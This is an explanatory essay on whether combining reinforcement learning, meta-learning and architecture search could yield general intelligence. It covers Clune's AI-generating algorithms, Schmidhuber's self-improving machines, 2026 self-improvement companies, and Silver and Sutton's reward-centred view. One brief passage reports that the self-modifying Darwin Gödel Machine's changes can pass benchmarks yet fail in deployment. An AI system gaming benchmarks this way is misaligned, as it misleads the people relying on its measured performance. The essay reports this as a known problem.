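# Combining reinforcement learning, meta-learning and architecture search as a route toward general intelligence: arguments and evidence

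## What the three methods are and how they fit together

Reinforcement learning (RL), meta-learning and neural architecture search are three branches of machine learning. RL trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Meta-learning trains a system to get better at learning new tasks. Architecture search automatically looks for a good network structure, including which layers to use, what operations they perform and how they connect. Each method uses a search to replace a design decision that a person would otherwise make. Some researchers, including the computer scientist Jeff Clune, who proposed "AI-generating algorithms", think that combining the three could lead to general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn many unfamiliar tasks efficiently and perform them well.

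A small maze can illustrate all three methods. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trained an agent to find a randomly placed target in a randomly generated maze, using only small colour images of its surroundings and the rewards it received.

### Reinforcement learning

At each time step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$ (here the layout, the target's location and the agent's own position). It takes an action $a_t$, receives a numerical reward $r_t$, and ends up in a new state. Its policy $\pi(a|s)$, usually a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each state. When the agent sees only part of the state, as in the maze, the policy has to be based on observations instead. One run from start to finish is called an episode.

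The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return, which Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, define as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T \,\right]$$

Here $T$ is the last time step of the episode and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma$ below 1, a reward counts for less the later it arrives. The expectation averages over randomness in the environment and in the agent's choices.

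The maze agent gets +1 for reaching the target, −0.001 for hitting a wall and −0.04 for every time step. Without discounting or wall hits, a 10-step route earns 0.6, a 52-step route earns about −1.1, and wandering for all 250 steps of an episode earns −10. Nobody shows the agent a route, but shorter routes earn more. Because the agent cannot know in advance how the environment will respond, policy-gradient methods use sampled episodes to estimate which small change to the policy's weights would raise the expected return, then make that change.

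Reinforcement learning takes a great deal of experience. Duan and colleagues note that the RL agents of the time needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of non-stop play to master an Atari game that a human player had learned in two hours. They attribute the difference largely to prior knowledge, which the agent lacks when it starts each game.

### Meta-learning and its two loops

Meta-learning is meant to supply that prior knowledge by placing one learning process inside another. The inner loop learns a single task, and the outer loop changes the learner so that the inner loop goes better. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* that a meta-learner improves over many episodes of learning, whereas an ordinary machine learning model improves over many pieces of data. When the tasks are RL tasks, this is called meta-RL.

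Beck and colleagues treat an RL algorithm as a function $f$ that takes the data $\mathcal{D}$ gathered on a task and returns the parameters $\phi$ of a policy. People normally write $f$ by hand. Meta-RL gives it adjustable parameters of its own, $\theta$, so that $\phi = f_\theta(\mathcal{D})$, and looks for the $\theta$ that does best on tasks $\mathcal{M}$ drawn from a task distribution $p(\mathcal{M})$:

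$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim p}\left[\, G_K + G_{K+1} + \dots + G_{H-1} \,\right]$$

$G_h$ is the discounted return of episode $h$, counting from 0, when $f_\theta$ does the learning, and $H$ is the number of episodes the agent gets on each task. $K$ is the index of the first episode whose return counts. If $K=0$, any reward lost to exploration counts against the agent from the first step. If $K=1$, the first episode's return is ignored, so the agent can take risks there.

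In the maze experiment $K$ is 0 and $H$ is 2. Each round of training draws one of 1,000 random combinations of layout and target, and the agent plays two episodes in it. Since the maze stays the same for both episodes, the highest-scoring strategy is to explore efficiently in the first and walk straight to the target in the second. No one programs that strategy in. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of RL with skills at several timescales, says meta-RL is appealing because training can find a property the learner needs in its environments without a person having to design it.

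What the outer loop adjusts differs from method to method, and three forms matter most.

It can adjust the starting point. In model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced, $\theta$ is the set of weights from which the agent begins every new task. On each sampled task $i$ the agent plays some episodes with those weights and takes an ordinary policy-gradient step of size $\alpha$:

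$$\phi_i = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta \hat{J}_i(\pi_\theta)$$

where $\hat{J}_i$ is the estimated return on that task. It then plays fresh episodes with the adapted weights $\phi_i$, and the outer loop moves the starting point by a step of size $\beta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i \hat{J}_i(\pi_{\phi_i})$$

The second formula measures the policy's performance after adaptation but updates the weights from before it, so computing the update requires differentiating through the adaptation step's own gradient. Such a derivative, of later performance with respect to whatever set up the learning, is called a meta-gradient. A good MAML starting point may therefore perform badly before adaptation, as long as a small update makes it perform well in whichever maze comes next.

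In the second form, the weights stay fixed after training, and the network learns by updating its memory. Duan and colleagues took this approach with a recurrent policy network, which carries a hidden state from each step to the next. At every step, the network took in the latest image, the previous action, the reward and a flag for the end of an episode. The hidden state stored what the agent learned about a maze. It carried over from the first episode to the second and reset for each new maze. A standard RL algorithm slowly trained the weights, which came to encode a faster RL algorithm, hence the name RL².

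It worked, but imperfectly. On 1,000 new mazes, the average successful route fell from 52.4 steps in the first episode to 39.1 in the second, and in 91.7% of mazes the second route was no longer than the first. Those figures come from the best of several training runs, and results varied a lot with the random initial weights. Sometimes the agent forgot where the target was and searched again. When it was given five episodes instead of the two it had trained on, it did not improve after the second.

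Adapting in this way, by using information in memory or in the input while the weights stay fixed, is called in-context learning. It doesn't require recurrence. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) argue in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that agents built on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, learn to do this during training even when nobody set out to build a meta-learner.

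In the third form, the outer loop finds the update rule itself, which MAML takes from human designers. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) introduced a method that finds an entire rule, covering both what the agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. Most human-designed algorithms have the agent predict value, meaning expected future reward, but a learned rule can use other predictions. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) reports that its rule came to predict such things as upcoming large rewards and how random the agent's own policy was about to become. A maze agent with a learned rule would start from random weights and train at length, using the new rule in place of the policy gradient. The hope is to find a general-purpose algorithm that does not depend on having seen similar mazes,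 though the search takes a great deal of experience. *GREMLIN* (2026) estimates that finding an early version of the rule of Oh and colleagues took roughly 34.2 billion steps of Atari play.

These forms of meta-learning should fail differently on unfamiliar tasks. Beck and colleagues note that MAML still runs a policy gradient in its inner loop, so under the right conditions it can keep improving even on a task unlike any in training. A memory-based learner can behave almost optimally on the tasks it trained on, but it has no hand-written algorithm to use outside them.

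### Architecture search

All of this takes the network's structure as given. In the maze experiment, Duan and colleagues chose two convolutional layers (which scan an image for local patterns) with 16 filters each, a fully connected layer of 256 units and a recurrent layer of 256 units. This was also architecture search, done by hand over very few candidates. They tried designs that reset part of the memory at each new episode, saw no improvement and kept the simpler design.

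Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, divide automatic architecture search into three parts. One is the search space, the set of structures the search may consider. In a simple search space, every network is a chain of layers, and the search chooses the number of layers and each layer's operation and width. In a popular alternative, the search designs only a small "cell" of a few operations, and people decide how to stack copies of it.

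The search strategy decides which candidate to try next. Evolutionary methods mutate good networks and keep the better offspring. RL can also choose candidates, with the choice of architecture as the action and the trained network's estimated performance as the reward. In gradient-based methods, each layer computes a weighted mixture of all the candidate operations, $y = \sum_i \alpha_i o_i(x)$. Training adjusts the weights $\alpha_i$, and at the end each layer keeps only the operation with the largest weight.

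The remaining part is performance estimation, which means scoring each candidate network. Training every network in full and testing it on held-out data is reliable but very slow. According to Elsken and colleagues, the 2017 work that made the field popular used 800 graphics processors for three to four weeks. Researchers therefore look for shortcuts. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a later survey, gives the example of training a network briefly and extrapolating its learning curve.

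In *Neural Architecture Search for Dense Prediction Tasks in Computer Vision* (2022) the problem has the same two-level shape as meta-learning:

$$A^* = \arg\min_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \mathcal{L}_{val}(w_A^*, A) \quad \text{where} \quad w_A^* = \arg\min_{w} \mathcal{L}_{train}(w, A)$$

The inner problem is to find the weights $w$ that minimise the error of an architecture $A$ on training data. The outer problem is to choose, from the search space $\mathcal{A}$, the architecture whose trained network has the lowest error on held-out validation data. Hospedales and colleagues therefore list architecture among the things an outer loop can learn, along with starting weights and update rules.

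### Three loops around one maze

Put an architecture search around the agent of Duan and colleagues and the result is three loops, each running many times inside the next.

| Loop | What it changes | One pass | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner loop | The agent's memory | Two episodes in one maze | Images and rewards in that maze |
| Outer loop | The network's weights | A batch of mazes | Total reward over both episodes |
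| Architecture search | The layers and connections | A whole training run, up to 5,000 weight updates, or a cheaper estimate of its result | Reward on mazes kept out of training |

Duan and colleagues used only the first two methods. *Differentiable Architecture Search for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) covers something close to the third, a gradient-based search for the networks of agents that play a suite of video games. On the suite's maze game, the network it found matched a standard human-designed one in one set-up (both had a normalised score of 1.0) and scored slightly lower in another (0.74 against 0.76). Those agents learned by ordinary RL, without meta-learning. The two experiments show that the pieces exist, but not whether combining them is worthwhile.

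### What people still have to supply

In *Automated Reinforcement Learning*, Refaei Afshar, Vanschoren and colleagues (2022) list the choices someone has to make before an RL agent can start: how to represent states and actions, what to reward, which algorithm to run, and settings that include the network's structure. They warn that even small changes to those settings can decide whether training is stable. Meta-learning can automate the choice of algorithm, and architecture search the choice of structure. These methods also require choices of their own, so people still have to specify mainly the reward, the tasks and the search space.

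A person chose the penalty of 0.04 for each time step in the maze. An outer loop can learn signals of this kind. Hospedales and colleagues describe methods that learn the inner loop's loss function, or extra prediction tasks that help with the main one. But the outer loop needs its own score to evaluate what it learns, and a person still has to choose that score.

Tasks are a bigger burden because a meta-learner needs so many. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that meta-RL shifts human effort from designing algorithms to building training environments and deciding which parts of the algorithm should be learned. RL can help somewhat with supplying tasks. In one scheme that Hoppmann and Scholz describe, a second agent learns to propose tasks and is rewarded for the gap between the learner's return and that of a stronger player. If the tasks are mazes, the proposer gets no reward for an impossible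 maze, which the stronger player also fails, or for one the learner has already mastered. This encourages it to propose mazes just beyond the learner's reach. People still have to write the parts from which it builds them.

The search space is the hardest of the three to automate. Elsken and colleagues note that using prior knowledge of good networks makes the space smaller and easier to search, but also introduces a human bias that may keep the search from finding anything new. There are at least two ways to reduce this bias, though people still choose the primitives in both. One is to start from primitive operations and let the search assemble them into larger and larger motifs. The other is to use meta-learning. In the modular methods that Hospedales and colleagues cover, the outer loop learns a set of reusable network parts and the inner loop recombines them for each task, so the search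 space is itself partly learned.

### What counts as general intelligence

Authors use the term "general intelligence" differently. Hoppmann and Scholz write of "human-like or even superior" agents, which defines it by comparison with people. It can also mean efficiently learning to do many unfamiliar tasks well, and several of the measures they define for meta-learners fit this sense well. Generalisation is how well performance holds up on new tasks from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution performance is how well it holds up on tasks from outside that distribution. Adaptation speed is how quickly performance rises with each round of learning, and sample-efficiency is how much experience the learner needs to reach a given level of performance.

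On these measures, the maze agent generalises well to new mazes of the training size, 5 by 5 cells. Duan and colleagues also tried it in mazes of 9 by 9 cells, with four times as many steps allowed. It still reached the target in 97.1% of first episodes, but its second route matched or beat the first in only 71.4% of mazes, down from 91.7% in the smaller ones. Its ability to find the target carried over better than its ability to learn from the first attempt, which is the ability that matters for general intelligence. Larger mazes are also only mildly unfamiliar. A fairer test would include tasks with quite different goals, but performance across such tasks is harder to measure. Hoppmann and Scholz point out that their rewards share no common scale, and that rescaling the rewards does not make them comparable.

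## The case for learning every part of an AI system

People still supply the reward, the tasks and the search space for all three methods. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposed handing most of that work to algorithms too. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would start from a few simple ingredients and learn everything else it needs to produce general AI, which Clune roughly defines as AI at least as smart as people.

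He calls the usual approach the manual path and divides it into two phases. Researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, then have to work out how to assemble them into a single, extremely complex machine. He places almost the whole field in the first phase, since most papers introduce or refine one block, and complains that researchers rarely mention the second. His list of candidate blocks, which he describes as very partial, has 58 entries, including convolution, attention, planning algorithms and theory of mind.

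An AI-GA would learn such blocks itself. Clune divides the necessary research into three "pillars": architectures, learning algorithms and environments. Architecture search and meta-learning cover the first two. An algorithm would handle the third by generating the training tasks, including their reward functions, and presenting them in an order that suits the learner.

Clune considers environments the hardest pillar and the least studied. His group took a first step with POET, which generates obstacle courses alongside the agents that learn to cross them. The outer loops can be slow and wasteful as long as the learner they produce learns quickly. Clune objects to calling this an evolutionary approach, because gradient methods could run the outer loops just as well.

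Some design work would remain. Clune says an AI-GA would not start from the laws of physics and "a soup of atoms". Its builders might decide in advance to use neural networks, certain kinds of artificial neuron, and populations of agents that can move between environments. He hypothesizes that they would need to find fewer such ingredients than researchers on the manual path, and could combine them more easily.

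He gives four main arguments for the approach.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Historical trend | Given enough data and computing power, learned parts have repeatedly outperformed hand-designed ones. Architectures, learning algorithms and training environments are still mostly hand-designed. | Learned versions will eventually replace these too. |
| Evolution | Darwinian evolution is a simple algorithm without a designer. It produced the human mind. | An algorithm can generate general intelligence. |
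| Computing power | Computing power will keep growing exponentially. Simple methods that can use it tend to win in the long run, and an AI-GA could use enormous amounts. | Time favours AI-GAs. |
| Combination | The manual path may need dozens or hundreds of parts. Parts interact unpredictably, and research teams are too small to assemble so many. | The manual path may stall in its second phase, which an AI-GA avoids. |

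Clune thought an AI-GA was more likely to reach general AI first, but with "high uncertainty", and he expected the manual path to produce better and more useful systems in the near to middle term. The abstract of his talk from the same year, *How Meta-Learning Could Help Us Accomplish Our Grandest AI Ambitions*, is bolder. It calls AI-GAs the fastest path to truly powerful AI and "an all-in bet on meta-learning". Even a 1% to 5% chance of being first, he wrote, would justify a matching share of the field's resources, and AI-GAs were getting very little.

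### The historical trend and the transformer

Clune's clearest example is computer vision. Programmers first tried to write whole vision systems by hand. Later they wrote only the features, such as HOG and SIFT, which summarise the edges and gradients in patches of an image, and an algorithm learned how to use them. From about 2012 they had enough data and computing power to train entire networks on raw images. These networks performed better and adapted to more tasks. Clune sees the same sequence in speech recognition and translation. He adds that by 2019 automatic search had also produced record-setting architectures on CIFAR and ImageNet, two image-classification benchmarks for which researchers had already optimised heavily.

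In vision, learning replaced hand-designed features, but people still designed the convolutional networks that learned the new features and the gradient descent that trained them. The vision results are therefore good evidence for learning an AI system's features, but much weaker evidence for learning its architecture or learning algorithm. For those, Clune had record results from architecture search and some meta-learning results, several of which he says came from small networks or simple problems.

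The transformer is the obvious test of the trend from hand-designed parts to learned ones. Clune names transformers among the blocks that the manual path builds and an AI-GA would try to learn. Researchers at Google designed the architecture by hand in 2017, and it still underlies today's language models. According to the trend, a learned replacement should have emerged as computing power grew, and the computing power available for training has grown enormously since then.

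A defender of the trend toward learned components could reply that Clune expected hand-designed systems to stay ahead for a while, as the image features HOG and SIFT did until 2012. Although the transformer architecture is designed by hand, much of what a transformer does is learned in training, including the learning algorithm it uses for in-context learning.

Both replies are reasonable, but together they make the trend hard to test. Clune gives no figure for how much computing power is enough, so any hand-designed part still in use may be one that learning hasn't replaced yet. He also writes that it would validate the AI-GA approach if the manual path needed only a few simple building blocks. On that reading, the transformer's success could support either side. The record suggests that people will keep handing the contents of AI systems over to learning, but it offers little evidence about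 when, or whether, they will do the same with the machinery.

### Evolution as an existence proof

Clune calls learning as much as possible "the only approach that we are certain can work", because evolution has already done it. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier used evolution to argue that human-level AI is feasible. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two versions of the argument.

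One version of the argument from evolution is that if a blind process could produce intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it somehow. Moravec compared this to birds, bats and insects, which showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it. But this version supports the manual path at least as much as it supports AI-GAs, since engineers designed aeroplanes rather than evolving them. The other version is that computers will soon be fast enough to run a search comparable to evolution's. This favours AI-GAs, but only if the computing power is attainable and intelligence was not a fluke.

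Shulman and Bostrom make a rough estimate of the computing power. They start with $10^{19}$ insects and give each a fruit fly's $10^5$ neurons, for a total of $10^{24}$. Adding other animals brings this to about $10^{25}$. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so replaying their whole history in one year means running those neurons $10^9$ times faster than life. Simulating one neuron in real time takes anywhere from about 1 floating-point operation per second (FLOPS), in models that lump neurons together, to about $10^{10}$ in very detailed ones. Multiplied out:

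$$10^{25} \times 10^{9} \times \left(10^{0} \text{ to } 10^{10}\right) = 10^{34} \text{ to } 10^{44} \text{ FLOPS}$$

The paper gives the range as $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$, though its own inputs imply a higher minimum. Either minimum is far above the $10^{16}$ FLOPS that the fastest supercomputer of the time managed. Ordinary computers were gaining a factor of ten every 6.7 years, which would add about 15 factors of ten in a century. By the paper's estimate, more hardware or longer runs would add only a few more.

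An engineer wouldn't have to repeat evolution's inefficiencies, though. Much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as those involved in the arms race between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. An engineer could select directly for intelligence, set tests of gradually rising difficulty, and score a candidate without simulating its whole life. Shulman and Bostrom say this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they know of no good basis for choosing among these figures. Their estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate an environment, which would be small for an abstract world and infeasible for one accurate down to the microscopic level.

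Clune accepts that evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation", but bets that researchers can identify what made it work and reproduce that with far less. The evolution argument depends on this bet. An AI-GA might be feasible if the savings are near 25 orders of magnitude, but not if they are only 5, and evolution's success doesn't show which figure is closer.

The other problem is a selection effect. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that only one life-bearing planet in $10^{1000}$ produces it. Anyone who wonders about the question will still live on a planet where it evolved, so they would see that evolution succeeded there whether intelligence is easy to evolve or almost impossible. Clune's narrow claim that evolution can produce intelligence still holds, since one success is enough to show it. But one success doesn't show that a second run would succeed too. If Earth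 was extraordinarily lucky, an AI-GA might have to simulate a vast number of Earths, which would multiply the computation required.

One reply uses the self-indication assumption, a rule for reasoning about one's own existence. Suppose a fair coin decides whether ten people exist or a thousand. Under this rule, each of them should, before learning anything else, consider the thousand 100 times more likely, because more observers would then exist. Similarly, far more observers like us would exist if intelligence were easy to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who began undecided should then consider easy evolution $10^{1000}$ times more likely than hard evolution. This answers the objection completely, but no realistic amount of biological evidence could outweigh such a number. The rule also requires anyone who gives any probability to the world containing infinitely many observers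 like us to become certain that it does.

People who reject the rule can still find evidence in other branches of life. The selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not on other branches. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. Crows and elephants also became clever separately from us. These cases make it less likely that the path from worm to clever animal required extraordinary luck.

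These animals don't provide evidence about the whole path to human-level intelligence. They all inherited a nervous system, which by Shulman and Bostrom's account evolved only once, so its origin could still have required a great deal of luck. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, although people may have prevented that by occupying the niche. An octopus's brain might also work in a way that doesn't scale up. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument moderately or not at all, depending on which theory of observer selection is right. That seems fair, and it leaves the amount of computation the search needs as the bigger worry for an AI-GA.

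### Computing power and the problem of combination

The search would need a lot of computation because each loop repeats the one inside it many times. *GREMLIN* estimates 34.2 billion steps for one learned update rule, so an architecture search that repeated the discovery for each of 1,000 networks would need about 34 trillion, not counting the generation of new environments. Shortcuts would reduce the total, but this is the kind of demand Clune means when he says an AI-GA can easily absorb more computing power.

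Clune cites the RL researcher Richard Sutton for the view that methods able to use growing computing power eventually outperform others. This is an advantage only if the computing power becomes available soon enough. He admits that the manual path uses it more efficiently, and says he'd be much more confident in AI-GAs if vastly more became available overnight. The argument also supports approaches other than AI-GAs, since large language models use additional computing power very well even though people designed their architecture and most of their training procedure.

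Deciding which of Clune's 58 blocks to include allows $2^{58}$, or about $3 \times 10^{17}$, different machines, even before choosing a variant of each block or a way to connect them. A block that helps in one machine may hurt in another. The most ambitious projects Clune knew of had combined roughly six to thirteen blocks. He thought that combining many more might take a very large team working on one machine for years, as in the Apollo program, whereas the research culture rewards small teams for publishing a few papers a year.

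But an automatic search has the same $3 \times 10^{17}$ machines to search, and more if it also invents its own blocks. It can test candidates faster than people can, but this helps only if good partial designs lead to better ones. AI-GAs also have the problem of combining their three pillars. According to Clune, nobody had tried this as of 2019, and a change to the architecture may well alter which learning algorithm works best.

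Later events have also weakened the premises of this argument, more than those of Clune's other three. AI companies have put very large teams to work on single language models, so the organisational obstacle was smaller than it seemed. Nobody had to perfect dozens of separate modules for memory, planning and causal reasoning before building those models. Clune had allowed for this, writing that the manual path might need only a few building blocks.

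### Schmidhuber's self-improving systems

The ambition is much older than Clune's paper. Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, traces it to his own diploma thesis. Genetic programming evolves computer programs by varying them and keeping the better ones. The thesis applied genetic programming to itself, so that evolution would improve the method of evolving programs, with another level above to improve that method, and so on. He estimates that computing was then about $10^8$ times more expensive than it is now.

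The extra levels distinguish this approach from most meta-learning, which has two loops and a fixed outer loop written by a person. For Schmidhuber, true self-improvement means writing the first learning algorithm in a universal programming language, with instructions that can change any part of the code, including the part that makes the changes. Learning a few settings doesn't qualify, nor does ordinary transfer from one set of images to another.

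A system like that needs some way to tell good changes from bad ones. In 1994 Schmidhuber proposed agents with self-modifying policies. Such an agent runs continuously without resets, so it can't try two versions of itself from the same starting point. An early change may also pay off only by enabling later ones. His success-story algorithm periodically compares the average reward since each surviving change with the average over a longer period that began earlier. If the average since the change isn't higher, the algorithm undoes the change. Schmidhuber reports that this worked well in challenging experiments. The test is sensible, but it may keep a useless change if the agent had good luck afterward.

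The Gödel machine, which he introduced in 2003, was meant to provide the guarantee. It runs a problem-solving program alongside a search for mathematical proofs. Its designer gives it axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows of its environment, and the utility $U$ it should maximise. It may replace its current code with a new program $p'$ only after it has proved that

$$\mathbb{E}[\,U \mid \text{switch to } p' \text{ now}\,] > \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid \text{keep searching}\,]$$

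The right-hand side includes every better rewrite that the search might still find. A proof therefore shows that switching now is better than both waiting and keeping the old code. Schmidhuber calls the machine optimal in this sense.

*Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) notes that such proofs are extremely hard to construct in practice. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. A better theorem prover would help, but it would still need suitable axioms. Whether a new learning rate will make a large network perform better depends on data the network hasn't seen and on an environment that nobody can describe completely. Researchers answer such questions by experiment. Gödel's incompleteness theorem adds a limit in principle. Some true statements have no proof within a given system, so the machine may have to pass up changes that would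 help.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system by Clune and a team from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, also modifies itself but does not require a proof that each change is an improvement. Fortune (2025) describes it as AI that evolves its own code to do better on a benchmark. Sakana AI reports that the system gained 30 percentage points on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, more than doubling its starting score. Without a proof, however, changes can pass benchmarks but fail in deployment, a problem the company lists among the failures it has met in two years of building self-improving systems.

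### What the 2026 companies kept and dropped

In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune treats "AI-generating algorithms" and "self-improving AI" as two names for the same thing, and says he recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence to work on it. The company, usually called Recursive, raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to Pulse 2.0's *Recursive*. Sakana AI has opened a laboratory for recursive self-improvement in Tokyo.

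Recursive's launch statement repeats two of the 2019 arguments almost unchanged. As Pulse 2.0 summarises them, hand-designed methods are giving way to AI-driven ones as data and computing power grow, and human intelligence came from open-ended processes that kept building on earlier discoveries. The company has dropped the earlier caution about which path would win. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* quotes it as saying that open-ended, self-improving AI will be the "fastest path to superintelligence". Clune is more measured about dates, and told Schlak that he puts the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. He has a large stake in the outcome, and his odds cover self-improving AI in general, not the three-pillar plan.

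The idea of starting from scratch has mostly disappeared. In 2019 Clune imagined a learner that began with the intelligence of a newborn and learned entirely in simulated worlds. Sakana AI builds on foundation models, which have already learned from a huge amount of human writing. The Darwin Gödel Machine started with a language model that could already program, and rewrote the software around it. Recursive does use "from scratch" to describe Flint, its first model, but in a different sense, since its *Introducing Flint* credits a team of people and AI agents with building the model.

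The change is only a partial reversal. Clune had already suggested in 2019 that an environment generator could draw on the internet for tasks, and he expected hybrids that would be hard to assign to either path. But evolution didn't start with human writing, so its success is no longer a direct precedent. On the other hand, the estimate of $10^{34}$ FLOPS or more no longer applies, because a pretrained model already contains much of what the search would have had to find. Recursive's statement now mentions cultural processes alongside evolutionary ones, and culture is the better comparison for a system that starts with other people's knowledge.

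The training signal has changed too. In 2019, Clune doubted that optimising for one very ambitious target could produce general AI, because steps that raise the score early on often lead to dead ends. He preferred a search that endlessly invents new challenges. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps many lines of descent alive, which helps it avoid dead ends, but it still measures progress against a fixed benchmark.

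Recursive and Sakana AI disagree about computing power. Recursive's approach resembles Clune's 2019 argument. Amazon announced a $410 million deal in July 2026 to run Recursive's automated research system on its cloud, and Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, expects the company's advantage to compound as the research loops run on their own. Sakana AI wants to build the most sample-efficient self-improving system rather than the one that uses the most computing power, and says one of its methods needed only 150 samples to solve hard optimisation problems. If that approach scales, Clune's argument about computing power matters much less than he thought.

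The outer loop at both companies now looks more like a research team than like evolution, because AI systems propose experiments, run them and build on the results. Zitong Yang, who defended a dissertation on self-improving AI at Stanford in March 2026, told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. He considers verification the main gap, because a system that can't tell whether its latest change was good may stall after one round. Clune left a similar problem open in 2019, when he wrote that he did not know what reward an environment generator should receive.

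## The case for reward and experience as the main ingredient

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, start from the reward, which Clune left open. They argue that an agent given a reward and a rich enough world will develop most of what people call intelligence because it needs it to obtain the reward. Their plans use meta-learning to help the agent learn faster and hardly include architecture search.

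### One goal for the whole agent

Silver and Sutton made this argument with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup in a 2021 paper, "Reward is enough". AI researchers usually give each ability its own goal, such as recognising objects for perception or predicting the next word for language. According to a McGill University lecture on the paper, also called *Reward is Enough*, this habit has led to great progress in specialised systems but has made them hard to combine. Clune made much the same complaint about the manual path. If a system had a single goal instead, its abilities would develop together.

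One of the paper's examples, which Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) quote in *Scalar reward is not enough*, is an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect a few, it has to recognise pebbles and pick them up. To collect more, it has to find beaches and understand how tides move pebbles. To collect more still, it may need to use tools and vehicles and persuade others to help.

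The lecture applies the same reasoning to perception and language. Unlike a classifier trained on labelled photographs, an agent that learns to see by acting has to decide whether turning its head is worth the time, and it can find keys by feeling in a pocket. A speaker who wants something has to fit the words to the listener and the situation, which a system may not learn from predicting text. Social skill should follow because other agents are part of the environment, and an agent can get more reward by predicting and influencing them. An agent that spends a long life in a complex world also keeps meeting new situations, and gets more reward if it generalises.

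AlphaGo is the main precedent. Earlier researchers had treated the shapes of stones, local tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate methods. AlphaGo's designers trained it to maximise wins, and it became good at all three. This is evidence that one goal can integrate several skills, but all of them belong to one game, which a computer can simulate perfectly.

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that its authors repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. Sutton's definition of intelligence partly supports this charge. In AIhub's interview *What is AI?* (2021), he defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, so a general ability to maximise reward is intelligence "almost by definition". Under that definition, the hypothesis can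 hardly be wrong, and it predicts little. The further claim that many simple rewards would be enough, in many environments, could be wrong.

### Human knowledge as a ceiling

Sutton trusts such a simple recipe because of a cycle he sees throughout 70 years of AI research, which he describes in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a method that uses more computation overtakes the program. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract.

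Sutton concludes that people should build in only "meta-methods" that can discover the world's complexity, not what people have already discovered. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can use any amount of computing power. He accepts learning methods designed by hand as long as they are general, whereas Clune wants algorithms to discover those methods too. However, the line between general methods and human knowledge is less clear than Sutton's essay suggests, because its computer vision example still relies on hand-designed convolution.

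In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) use the lesson to criticize systems that learn mainly from human data, including language models. They argue that strong models have used up most of the high-quality data, or soon will, and that this data can't contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. They also object to training on human judgements of an agent's answers. If an expert approves or rejects each answer before anyone has seen its consequences, the agent can't learn a strategy that the expert underrates. An agent trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and it would have kept doing so without experiments of its own.

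Their remedy is "grounded" reward, a signal that comes from the consequences of an action. A person can still supply it by tasting a cake, for example, but even an expert can't supply it by only reading the recipe. They also envisage agents with one long stream of experience, as animals have, instead of short conversations. A health assistant could follow a user's sleep and activity for months and learn which of its advice worked.

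The point about expert judgement seems strong where good ideas are hard to recognise, but weak where checking is easier than finding, as when a mathematician confirms a proof she would never have found. The point about novelty is weaker than it seems, because a system may derive a new theorem from old ones in its training data. Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, which achieved a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more, about a thousand times as many, by interacting with a formal proof checker.

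### Learning that never stops

Meta-learning enters this programme in several places, including the reward. Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to turn grounded signals into a reward suited to what the user wants. For the goal "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, sleep and step counts. The agent learns to maximise that reward, while the user's reported satisfaction slowly adjusts the network that defines it. This adjustment is an outer loop around the agent's own learning, and it lets a small amount of human feedback guide a large amount of that learning.

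Sutton's OaK (options and knowledge) architecture takes the idea further. An option is a learned way of behaving, with a rule for when to stop. According to *The OaK Architecture* (Amii, 2025), every part of the agent learns continually, and each weight has its own learned step size.

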